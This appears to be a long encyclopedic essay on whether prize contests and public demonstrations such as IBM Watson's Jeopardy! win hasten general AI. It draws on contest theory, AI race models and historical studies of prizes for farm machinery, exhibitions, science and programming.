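# Whether prize competitions and public demonstrations speed up progress toward general artificial intelligence

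## The argument that visible contests bring general AI closer

Companies, government agencies and private donors have staged contests and public demonstrations of artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. Some people in the field believe these events bring general AI closer by drawing money and talent into research. Others think the events only publicize progress that would have come anyway, or steer researchers toward narrow problems.

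A television quiz set off one round of this dispute in 2011. From 14 to 16 February, *Jeopardy!* broadcast two games between its two top living players and Watson, a question-answering system that IBM had spent about four years building. Powers (2011), a novelist who previewed the match for *The New York Times*, described a machine the size of a small camper van, with roughly 2,500 processor cores and 200 million pages of text. Watson won the $1 million prize, which IBM promised to charity. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reported that Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, conceded on his video screen with a joke about "our new computer overlords". A blog post of that week, *What does Watson's victory really mean?* (2011), compared the prize with the project's estimated cost of $1 billion, so the prize money can hardly have been IBM's reason for building Watson.

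Watson did little besides answer quiz questions, so it was an open question from the first evening of the contest whether a win could bring general AI closer.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, including tasks nobody built it for. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does one kind of task. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, Jim Rutt credits the term AGI to Ben Goertzel. Goertzel is an American researcher who leads OpenCog, an open-source project to build such a system.

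The events come in several kinds. With an inducement prize, a sponsor promises money or honour to whoever first, or best, meets a stated goal. In 2006, for example, Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 per cent improvement in its predictions of film ratings. A recognition prize, such as the Turing Award in computer science, rewards work already done. In a public demonstration, the makers of an AI system show or release it so that people outside the field can see what it can do. The Watson match was a demonstration with a prize attached. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A well-known example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. These kinds overlap, since a sponsor can run a contest on a benchmark and a record score can become a demonstration.

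### Four links

The argument that such events hasten general AI runs through four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. People outside the field notice the event.
2. Their notice brings money and people into AI.
3. The money and people produce work that nobody would otherwise have done.
4. That work makes AI more general.

Attention is the easiest of these to get, but it can fade quickly, or the audience can dismiss the event as a stunt. The day after Watson's win, a blogger at The New Atlantis called it "one giant leap for robot publicity, but only a small step for robotkind", arguing that Watson was mostly search-engine technology with a little language processing on top. A month later, Goertzel told a Danish website that he had seen only a temporary rise in interest among people in the media. He published the interview in English (Goertzel 2011, *Transhumanisten Interview*).

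Public attention brings in resources only if it reaches people who control budgets or are choosing careers, and it also matters who receives those resources. *What does Watson's victory really mean?* pointed to a better image for IBM among students and to early co-development contracts. These are real gains, but they went to IBM. The argument about general AI depends far more on spillovers, meaning the effects of a contest or demonstration on people and projects that took no part in it. One company's team is a small part of the field, and a contract to adapt a quiz machine for a customer's business does not in itself help a laboratory elsewhere that is working on general methods.

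The claim that nobody would otherwise have done the work is the hardest to test, because no one can observe what would have happened without the event. It fails if the investors would have invested anyway, or if the new recruits came from projects that were just as useful.

The claim about generality requires capability progress, meaning growth in what AI systems can do. Attention, spending and publications can all grow without it. Capability progress may also be narrow, since a field can get much better at quizzes and no better at anything else. There is no agreed way to tell narrow progress from general progress. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, believed in a clear conceptual distinction between narrow and general AI, but admitted that it would be hard to turn into a rigorous test. They added that a workshop of a dozen specialists, held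 largely to devise such tests, reached no definitive conclusions.

### Additional money and early money

A rise in funding after an event proves little about the event's effect. Suppose investors put $100 million into AI in the year before a televised contest and $160 million in the year after it, but spending was already growing and would have reached $130 million without the contest. The contest then accounts for only $30 million of the $60 million increase. That $30 million is the contest's additionality for the year, meaning the part of the effort or progress that would not have occurred without it.

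| Invented case | First year after ($ million) | Second year after ($ million) | Both years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contest | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| Contest, and investors only come sooner | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Contest, and some investors are new | 160 | 190 | 350 |

If the contest only makes investors commit money sooner than they would have anyway, the effect is called pull-forward, and the two-year total does not change. The contest still has an effect, because $30 million of work starts up to a year early, which is relevant to when general AI arrives. If some of the investors are new, the contest adds $50 million over the two years.

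Nobody could tell these two cases apart from the first year's figures alone. The no-contest case is even harder to assess because nobody can observe it. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the earlier trend or from a similar field that had no contest.

The amount that advances general AI is smaller still, because only some of the additional $50 million pays for methods that carry over to other tasks. If that share is a tenth, the contest has bought $5 million of work toward general AI. It may also have drawn researchers away from such work, since those who join a quiz project have usually left something else, which may have been research on general learning methods.

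### The AGI Sputnik moment

Goertzel gave the argument its best-known form. He hoped for an AI demonstration with the effect of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in October 1957 was followed by the space race and years of public funding. *AGI Sputnik Moment*, a wiki entry by Alex_Altair, pedrochaves and habryka on the online forum LessWrong, traces the phrase to a 2011 interview, but Goertzel was already using it in October 2010. His interest in it then was practical, because he had a design for a general AI but no money to build it. He wanted roughly $5 million a year for five years so that about 33 people could build a system with the abilities of a toddler.

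Goertzel reported talking to several people who could afford to fund his project and respected it, but were not confident enough that it would work. If they asked an AI expert at a local university, they were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. An impressive demonstration would let them judge for themselves, but Goertzel recognized that he needed money to build one.

In the 2011 interview, he estimated that the remaining work was large-scale software engineering plus a dozen or so closely coordinated research problems, each the size of a doctoral thesis, perhaps 50 to 100 person-years in all. He thought human-level AI might come in 2020 or in 2035, "depending on funding and attention". If he was right, the case for a Sputnik moment is strong, because the obstacle is disbelief among funders and a demonstration is a good way to change their minds. The case is weaker if nobody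 yet knows how to build human-level AI, because the money that follows a demonstration would then achieve much less.

He did not set the bar for the demonstration at full general AI, or even at the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The audience only had to come away feeling that the system understood something. He offered some candidates:

- a version of Watson that could explain why its answers were true, and not merely where it had looked them up
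- a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had said no robot would ever do
- a robot that could join in and learn at preschool like a three-year-old, which was Goertzel's own project

Goertzel hoped to have something of this kind within five years and was aiming for full human-level AI by 2023. OpenCog met neither target. He had said both depended on funding, so missing them doesn't prove him wrong, but it is a reason to treat his estimate of 50 to 100 person-years with caution. He also stood to gain from the argument because he led a project that was looking for a donor.

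Goertzel and Pitt later defined the moment more precisely, as a technological achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and to policymakers that useful human-level AI is possible in the short to medium term. Writing by then about regulation, they argued that after such a moment some countries might ban the research, but others would continue it for the benefits, and development would move faster than any treaty. They allowed for one exception, which also applies to the argument about speed. The moment could prove "largely illusory" if severe technical bottlenecks lay between the demonstration and full general AI. The demonstration would then have convinced its audience, and the money would have been spent, without bringing general AI much closer.

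The comparison with Sputnik is imperfect because the satellite directly demonstrated that people could put objects in orbit, while a quiz-winning computer is not an example of general AI, even on a small scale. Alex_Altair and colleagues address this by calling the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov a "narrow AI Sputnik moment", which leaves open whether such moments advance general AI. Sputnik's own effect is also uncertain. The United States had already announced a satellite programme in 1955, so, as with AI contests, it is unclear how much of the later spending was additional and how much would have happened eventually anyway.

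Goertzel did not think Watson qualified. He said the win would do no harm but was too specialised to make human-level AI feel near and inevitable. Watson could answer one question and then fail at another that any person could have answered from the same knowledge. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was more impressed. In February 2011 he took Watson's skill with puns and allusions as a sign that machines were beginning to master human language. He had long forecast human-level AI for 2029, based on steady exponential growth in computing, so he saw the match as confirming a schedule that computing power had already set. Goertzel thought the schedule depended on funders and that this match was unlikely to persuade them.

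### A marker of progress, or a detour

Kurzweil's reading leads to the first rival view, that demonstrations mark progress rather than cause it. Nobody can stage a demonstration before the hardware and methods exist, and a large company is unlikely to risk losing on national television, so it waits until it expects to win. By then most of the capability is in place. Watson fits this view well. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Communications of the ACM that the breakthrough lay in "how we pulled everything together," meaning existing techniques such as language processing, information retrieval and machine learning. On this view, funding rises after a demonstration because investors are responding to the advances that made it possible. Without the demonstration, they would have responded to the next product or paper.

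People who work on general AI have given this view some support. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll that Goertzel helped run among participants at a 2009 conference on general AI. Their median date for an even chance that AI would pass the Turing test was 2040. When asked to imagine $100 billion in new funding (mistyped as $1 billion for some), they moved their forecasts by only a few years. The participants would have received some of that money, so they had no obvious motive to play down its effect. If they were right, any funding that a quiz show brings to the field could move the date by very little. But the group was small, and it made its forecasts before researchers had learned how far neural networks improve with more computing power, which money can buy.

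The marker view, however, assumes that the system on show would have been built anyway, which may not be true. Watson took about four years and a great deal of IBM's money. If IBM would not have paid for that without a televised match at the end, then the prospect of the match led to some additional work before the event.

The other opposing view is that contests do harm. Henry Lieberman, an AI researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory, argued this in *A Worthwhile Contest for Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review on the day the match began in 2011. He argued that science advances when researchers learn general principles, and that a team can win a contest with tricks that teach nobody anything. In his view, contests encourage secrecy between rivals and reward incremental gains in very specialised areas, measured by a single test on a single day. They also let organisers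 choose the problem, when science needs researchers who are free to choose their own. He added that the press celebrates the winner while most of the losers have wasted their time and money. He accused DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, of browbeating researchers into its contests, driving off creative people who would not "gamble with the rent money", and setting the field back by years.

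That last claim is Lieberman's judgement, not a measured result, and by his own account he had turned down countless invitations to compete. But the mechanism he describes is plausible, and it is a more serious objection to the four-link argument than the marker view is. If events only mark progress, contests are harmless, but if Lieberman is right, a contest that succeeds in drawing notice, money and people can leave general AI further away as a result.

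He made an exception for Watson. IBM was not competing against other laboratories in the match, and it had been fairly open about its methods. He thought it was healthy for the field that somebody occasionally tried to make all the existing techniques work together. He also hoped that Ferrucci's team would become role models for young people put off by the field's reputation for chasing the impossible, as the astronauts had been for an earlier generation.

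## What the theory of contests predicts

Economists model a contest by asking how much a competitor would spend to win it. Their models help identify when a prize draws extra effort into a field and when it misdirects effort, but they cannot show what Watson's victory did for AI.

### What a purse does to effort

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, gives the standard formula, in which an entrant's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by the total effort of all entrants. Its expected profit is that chance times the prize, minus what it spends whether it wins or loses.

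Suppose the prize is $1 million and there is one rival, who spends $250,000. An entrant that spends $100,000 has a 29 per cent chance of winning. Spending another $10,000 would add about two percentage points, worth $19,800, so it should spend more. Once it has spent $250,000, a further $10,000 would add slightly less than one point, worth $9,800, so it should stop. The rival is in the same position. If both spend $250,000, neither can gain by changing only its own spending, an outcome economists call a Nash equilibrium.

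With *n* identical entrants and a prize *V*, each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

| Entrants | Effort each | Total effort | Share of the $1 million prize spent | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | 80% | $40,000 |

When a contest has more entrants, each puts in less effort because each has a smaller chance of winning, but total effort rises towards the value of the prize. A sponsor who wants one very thorough attempt should therefore limit the number of entrants.

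A larger prize can also draw more people away from other productive work. In a version of the model that Corchón describes, people enter until the contest pays no better than that work. If the other work earns $40,000, a $1 million prize attracts five entrants. A $4 million prize attracts ten, who together spend $3.6 million. The five additional entrants also each give up work worth $40,000 to them, a cost that isn't included in the contest's accounts.

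### Why entrants can spend more than the purse

In these examples, total spending always stays below the value of winning. But the prize money may be only a small part of that value. If the winner of a $1 million prize can also expect $2 million from new customers, investors and publicity, then winning is worth $3 million. Five entrants will spend $480,000 each, a total of $2.4 million, which is more than twice what the sponsor pays. Watson is an extreme case, because it cost IBM far more than the prize it won.

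In contest theory, entrants' effort depends only on how much more they gain by winning than by losing. Publicity that every entrant receives will attract more entrants, but it gives none of them a reason to try harder.

Entrants can also overspend through bad luck or bad judgement. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* analyses contests in which the highest spender always wins. Entrants therefore have to spend unpredictably, because a rival could narrowly outspend anyone whose spending was predictable. Their total spending is on average no more than the prize is worth, but it exceeds the prize's value in 44 to 50 per cent of contests, depending on the number of players. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites laboratory experiments in which participants also often overspent.

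The same formula suggests that a cash prize can do little for a technology that is already commercially valuable, because effort rises in proportion to the value of winning. If five companies are racing for a market worth $10 billion, an extra $1 million raises their total effort by 0.01 per cent. A contest could still have a large effect if it changed what people believed the market was worth, which is how Goertzel's Sputnik moment is meant to work.

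### A race that only the strongest team enters

*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the development of general AI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. Unlike in the standard version, a team's research can fail even if it has no rivals, and each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, provided it does not expect to lose money.

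A team's chance of winning is *a* × *x*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *x* is its own investment, *y* is its rival's, *a* is the best chance the team's technology allows, and *b* reflects the difficulty of the research. For example, two teams might compete for a prize worth $1 billion, with a *b* of $100 million for both. Team A's technology allows at most a 40 per cent chance of winning, and team B's at most 30 per cent.

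A team breaks even when the two teams' combined investment equals *a* times the prize, minus *b*, which is $300 million for A and $200 million for B. A will keep investing until the total reaches $300 million, at which point B would get back only about 75 cents on each dollar. So A invests $300 million and B stays out. A then has a 30 per cent chance of success, leaving a 70 per cent chance that nobody succeeds.

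Naudé and Dimitri concluded that a race to general AI would never have many serious competitors. They welcomed this because they feared a crowded race would lead teams to neglect safety.

They then added an intermediate prize for an advanced AI that falls short of dominating the market. Suppose this prize is worth $200 million and A's technology allows at most a 50 per cent chance of winning it. A's expected reward for research goes up, so it now breaks even at $400 million and invests that much. Its chance of winning the main prize rises from 30 to 32 per cent. Naudé and Dimitri's formula would put it at 40 per cent, but that counts the value of the second prize as if it were a chance of winning the first. After correcting for this, the second prize still raises A's chance of winning the main one, as they found, but the gain is small for an extra $100 million of research.

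Most of this gain comes from the extra money. If the sponsor instead took the $200 million out of the main prize, A would invest $320 million and its chance of winning would be only about 30.5 per cent.

### How much depends on winner-takes-all

The prediction that only one team enters depends more on what the teams want than on whether the winner takes all. The intermediate prize makes the contest less winner-takes-all, yet only the strongest team competes. In the standard contest the winner takes all, but Corchón shows that at least two entrants stay in even when they are unequal, because they seek profit and don't compete hard enough to drive each other out.

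Naudé and Dimitri found the same when they let the leading team maximise profit. In the example above, A would then invest $100 million if it were alone, which is low enough for B to enter. They end up investing $75 million and $125 million, and the chance that either succeeds is 22.5 per cent. General AI is less likely even though there are now two competitors instead of one, because A is no longer willing to spend all its expected winnings on research.

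The speed of a race is more sensitive to how the prize is divided. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms rush to deploy general AI even when they expect to lose by doing so. A catastrophe would hit every firm equally, so the risk of one doesn't affect whether a firm prefers to go first or second. If the winner has to share enough of the prize, the rush ends. This does not contradict Naudé and Dimitri, because their second prize adds a reward for research, whereas sharing reduces the advantage of being first.

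Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the effect numerically with a model of the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three laboratories compete and 69 months under a common limit on research. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 44 to 65 per cent of the added risk of catastrophe, depending on how dangerous it is to proceed at full speed. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest to match it, so these figures are not evidence that laboratories race. They do suggest that a large enough commercial prize can speed up progress toward general AI without any sponsor.

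### What rivals learn from a demonstration

Competitors also learn from a public demonstration how far one team has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this knowledge affects teams' caution. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

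Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
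| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8 and 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1. The leader in a close race has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay in front. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability counts for little, as in the last row.

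In this model, a demonstration makes the teams less careful if it reveals a close race and lets the leader take more care if it reveals a big lead. The model doesn't include dates, so it supports a claim about speed only if skipping precautions saves time.

The result also depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and found that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads decide the race. They expect luck to matter most when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and small leads to matter most when a technology improves on an existing one. General AI has looked like the first kind of problem for most of its history, but building a larger version of last year's model is closer to the second.

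Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once, so no team can slow down in response to another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both can stop before the danger outweighs the profit. If they find out late, they go further, and if the delay is very long, they may never stop. A second paper by the same authors, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, since a firm can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

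An occasional demonstration is a poor substitute for openness. The company chooses the date and what to show, and rivals know that it may have worked in secret for years beforehand. The demonstration also shows that something works, but not how. In Gan's model, laboratories slow down if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can then get ahead. A demonstration without publication lets the leader keep its lead and may give the others a reason to hurry.

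### Prizes or grants

To award a grant, a funder has to pick somebody in advance and trust them to work hard. With a prize, the funder can leave entry open and pay only for success, but has to define what counts as success. Economists therefore tend to recommend prizes when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is unknown, especially if the market would not pay for the result.

Several attempts are also worth having when the route is unknown. If five teams try independent approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. But teams may duplicate each other's work and, unlike grant recipients, they need to find funding before they win any money.

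General AI suits a prize in that the route to it is unknown, but it lacks a clear goal and already has a market. Participants in the workshop that Goertzel and Pitt described could not agree on a test for general AI. A sponsor can use a vaguer goal by setting a deadline and having judges pick the best entry, but the judges still need a way to compare entries. They will probably score entries on chosen tasks, and entrants will work on raising their scores.

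Contest theory predicts that teams will spend on whatever raises their score most per dollar. Corchón describes entrants as spending to gain merit or influence "in the jury's eyes". Suppose a dollar spent on general methods raises a team's score by one point, and a dollar spent on tricks fitted to the test raises it by three. A team that wants to win will spend everything on tricks, and a larger prize will lead it to spend more on them. Lieberman criticizes contests for this effect, which can occur even when everyone acts in good faith.

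Sponsors can define the modest goals of intermediate prizes precisely, but these prizes can also draw teams away from the main line of research. Naudé and Dimitri assumed that the same research leads to both the lesser result and the full one. If a team can instead reach the lesser goal by a shortcut that doesn't help with the full one, an intermediate prize gives it a reason to take the shortcut. Winning at *Jeopardy!* was a precise goal of this kind, and IBM reached it with a narrow system.

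## Studies of prizes outside AI

Contest theory gives reasons to expect that a prize will draw effort into a field, but it doesn't show how much of that effort will be new. Economists have tried to measure this for farm machinery, industrial exhibitions, scientific research and computer programming. Few of their studies convincingly compare the results with what would have happened without the prize, and several of those that do are about the nineteenth century.

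### The missing comparison

Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, uses the Archon X Prize to show why it is hard to tell whether a prize speeds up progress. Its sponsors offered $10 million for a method of sequencing 100 human genomes in 10 days at less than $10,000 each. Several firms were already investing in better sequencing methods, and the sponsors may have picked the goal for the same reason as the firms, because it looked useful. A win alone would therefore not show that the prize had sped up progress.

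Williams recommends comparing the technology targeted by the prize with similar technologies that had attracted investment at a similar rate until the sponsors announced the prize. Every such estimate assumes that the rates would have stayed similar without the prize, which nobody can check.

She suspects that many prizes mainly speed up progress that would have happened anyway, which can still be very valuable. New vaccines have often reached poor countries 10 to 15 years after rich ones, so a sponsor who shortens that delay saves lives even if the vaccine already exists.

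### A century of farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. The Society announced its prizes a year before each annual show. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and 1,986 won awards. Judges tested reapers on working farms during the harvest, and in 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. An improved machine by the American Cyrus McCormick won it the following year.

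Some manufacturers thought the prizes encouraged too much innovation. One complained in 1856 that somebody would always be trying to find an improvement, and that there was no knowing where it would end.

Brunt and colleagues sorted the entries and British patents into categories of machinery, then checked whether a category attracted more of either when the Society offered prizes for it. This method could mislead if the Society offered prizes for machinery that inventors were already improving. Between 1856 and 1872, however, the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation. Implements for tillage and drainage came up in one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting in the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. Inventors' own bursts of activity are unlikely to have followed the same timetable, so the rotation serves as a natural experiment, approximating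 random assignment.

For those years, Brunt and colleagues estimated these increases within a category:

| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 12% | under 1% | no clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | no clear effect | 8% | 18% |
| One more gold medal | 144% | 16% | 23% |

Owners had to pay £50 to keep a patent in force beyond the third year, so renewal suggests that the invention had some value.

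Cash prizes attracted entries but led to hardly any new patents. A typical cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one machine, so winners probably gained more from the advertising than from the cash. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23 per cent, but raising the average value of the prizes did not increase entries.

The evidence for medals is weaker than the table suggests. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the century, and seems to have offered them alongside cash. When Brunt and colleagues allowed for the cash, the estimated effect of a gold medal on entries fell from 144 to 11 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero. In another version of the calculation, it was still 89 per cent. An extra medal of any kind also went with more patents but no more entries, which is odd if prizes work by drawing people into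 a contest.

The results also depend heavily on the period. The prizes had no measurable effect on patents over the full century, or between 1853 and 1880, which includes the rotation years. If the Society had favoured active categories when it was free to choose, its prizes should have looked more effective outside the rotation, but they looked less effective. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation gave inventors longer to prepare, and that prizes may have become less informative as communications improved. Both explanations are plausible, but so is chance, since the patent estimates for the rotation years come from only 159 observations in ten categories.

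Inventors also knew in advance when their category would come up, and Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back their work until then. Even a little delay would produce the pattern in the table. Suppose inventors would normally file 100 plough patents a year, but in each of the two years without a plough prize they hold back four until the prize year. The counts are then 96, 96 and 108. Patents appear to rise by 12.5 per cent in the prize year, although nobody has invented anything extra and some inventions have been delayed.

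The rise in invention may also have come from inventors moving from one kind of machine to another. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation, 95 changed category, but Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found no sign that the prizes made such moves more likely. In 2011 they concluded that redirected effort could not explain the rise, but in the published article, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they accepted that it explained part of it.

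Brunt and colleagues' most relevant result for AI concerns inventors who patented farm machinery but never entered the Society's contests. In the rotation years, a gold medal was associated with a 36 per cent rise in these inventors' renewed patents, compared with 23 per cent for all inventors. The researchers think people learned from the prize list which improvements were likely to be profitable. If so, this was the kind of spillover on which the argument about general AI depends. But the larger rise among people who were not competing could also mean that something else, such as demand from farmers, led to both the medals and the patents. The rotation determined which machines were due for a trial, but the Society could presumably still choose which of them to offer a gold medal for.

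### Publicity after the Great Exhibition

A public demonstration is more like an award at an exhibition, where the audience learns about something that already exists. Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied the awards at London's 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition, which had 6 million visitors. Using American patent records, they found that patenting for prize-winning exhibits rose by 40 per cent after 1851 compared with other exhibits.

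Moser and Nicholas concluded that publicity for promising fields may be an important part of how such awards encourage invention. They compared the prize-winners with technologies that received attention without a prize when *Scientific American* described them on its front page.

Selection could explain some of the 40 per cent, because judges try to pick promising exhibits, which inventors might have built on anyway. Moser and Nicholas allowed for earlier trends in each technology, which accounts for fields that were already growing but not for judges' ability to tell that a field was about to grow. The magazine's editors may have had the same foresight.

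Nicholas found a similar effect in Japan, where organisers had awarded 1.2 million prizes at 8,503 competitions by 1911. Williams puts the increase in patents at about 30 per cent. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, adds that the increase occurred only in the less technologically developed parts of the country and that the estimate is imprecise.

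That regional difference makes sense if prizes work by spreading news, because they should have the largest effect where news is scarce. AI researchers hear about each other's results quickly, so they learn little from an award. Investors and students outside the field know less, and they are the people a demonstration has to convince.

### How a research topic grows after a prize

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) provides the best evidence on whether prizes attract talent. The study used data on over 11,000 research topics in 19 disciplines and nearly all recognised scientific prizes. These were recognition prizes, and according to Kudymowa and colleagues the data covered 405 of them, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin and colleagues matched each prizewinning topic with similar topics that had not won, and compared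 how they changed over the five to ten years after the prize.

| Outcome | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Scientists who stayed | 55% more |
| New entrants | 37% more |
| Star scientists who joined | 47% more |

Funding did not account for the growth, so scientists seem to follow prestige even when it brings no extra research money. This supports the claim that public recognition attracts people to a field, but not the claim that it attracts money.

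As with the exhibition, selection is a concern. Prize committee members usually know their field well and may honour a topic just as insiders begin to see its importance. Matching it to a topic with a similar past record would not remove the problem, because that growing interest may not yet show in the record.

The comparison also does not show whether science as a whole gained any scientists. Suppose two topics would each have attracted 100 new scientists, but a prize for one of them leads 16 people to choose it over the other. The prizewinning topic then has 116 newcomers, 38 per cent more than the other topic's 84, but the total is still 200. Jin and colleagues found a difference of about that size.

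Prizes do appear to draw attention away from work similar to the winner's. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, who found that scientists working on topics close to a prizewinner's received fewer citations because of the prize. The winner's extra citations made up for this loss only in fields that had previously attracted little attention. General AI was arguably such a field in 2011, when Goertzel was looking for a donor. That is hard to argue now, so a prize for one approach to AI is more likely to take people from another.

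### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan takes a much less favourable view of prizes. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) surveys British, French and American records and argues that economists rely on inaccurate success stories. Williams, for instance, repeats the common account that the French government bought the patent on Daguerre's photographic process in 1839 and made it free to use, after which others quickly improved it. Khan searched the patent records and found that Daguerre had never held a French patent. He had won a state pension by claiming that he could not patent the process, while applying for a patent in England under an agent's name.

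In her account, the societies that regularly offered prizes had a poor record. The French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had offered 184,000 francs by 1820 but paid out only 41.6 per cent, in some cases because nobody entered. The Royal Society of Arts in London gave just 7.3 per cent of its awards by value to manufacturing between 1754 and 1782, when British industry was beginning to grow rapidly. It also refused to reward patented inventions, so people with important discoveries took out patents and ignored its prizes.

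Khan collected some 20,000 entries from industrial fairs in the United States and found that wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals, though most of the variation in awards remained unexplained. *Going for Gold* (Khan, 2021) reports a similar pattern at Massachusetts fairs between 1837 and 1874, where awards were unrelated to an invention's commercial success. Khan found that patents led to more inventions in nearby counties but did not find this effect for prizes.

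Much of this is evidence against badly run prizes, and the Royal Agricultural Society avoided some of their faults. It accepted patented machines, and its engineers measured how well they worked. Measurement matters because entrants have little reason to do better work if awards depend on wealth or luck. Khan could be right, and so could Brunt and colleagues, if prizes encourage useful work only when judges can measure it.

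Khan makes a stronger case when she doubts that prizes produced important inventions. She cites Samuel Sidney, a nineteenth-century writer who studied prizes for ten years and concluded that even the Royal Agricultural Society had failed to develop any truly significant invention. Brunt and colleagues point out that 63 per cent of the machines on a later economist's list of important agricultural inventions appear in their data. But an inventor could bring a machine to the show without having built it for the prize. For example, McCormick received his first reaper patent in 1834, five years before the Society's first show.

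Her findings are less damaging to the Crystal Palace study. She warns that exhibitions were a poor sample of the world's inventions. In 1851, 53 per cent of exhibitors came from Britain and its dependencies and only 3.6 per cent from the United States. The 40 per cent figure may therefore not apply more widely, but Moser and Nicholas compared winners with other exhibits at the same event, so the biased sample does not invalidate their comparison. If the judges were as arbitrary as she believes, the comparison is more convincing, because winners and losers would have been much alike to begin with.

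The disagreement over spillovers remains. Khan looked for them near the prize-winners, so her method would tend to miss any effect on inventors elsewhere in the country who read about an award in a magazine. She writes that "the jury is still out" on whether prizes led to more invention.

### Experiments with programmers

Researchers can rule out selection by assigning people to different prizes at random. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani did this with TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. As Williams describes the experiment, more than 500 elite programmers worked for 10 days on a problem from NASA. Some groups competed for $1,000 and others for a prize without cash, and the $1,000 nearly doubled performance. Letting programmers choose between competing and working in a team had about as large an effect.

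Cash had a much larger effect in this experiment than on farm patents, possibly because the two studies measured different things. The programmers had a defined problem they could make progress on within days, and the prize affected how well they did once they had started. The experiment does not show what they would otherwise have done with those 10 days, or whether their solutions were useful for other problems.

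Contest platforms also provide evidence on how many people a sponsor should admit. Kudymowa and colleagues summarise an analysis of 10,000 software contests by Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Lakhani. Entrants put in more effort when they had fewer rivals, as the standard contest formula predicts. But when it was very uncertain how to solve the problem, having more entrants produced better results overall. In a study of 166 scientific challenges, Jeppesen and Lakhani found that people from fields distant from the problem were more likely to succeed.

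Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons ran a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prizes, and found that a single prize led to more novel work than several smaller ones. Hofstetter and colleagues, whose study Kudymowa and colleagues also summarise, found the same in single contests. But when one contest followed another, people who won nothing in the first put less effort into the second.

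These results suggest that an open contest with one large prize suits a problem as uncertain as general AI, at least if the sponsor runs it only once. A sponsor who plans to repeat the contest every year has more reason to reward several entrants, so that the losers come back.

### Do prizes attract several times their value?

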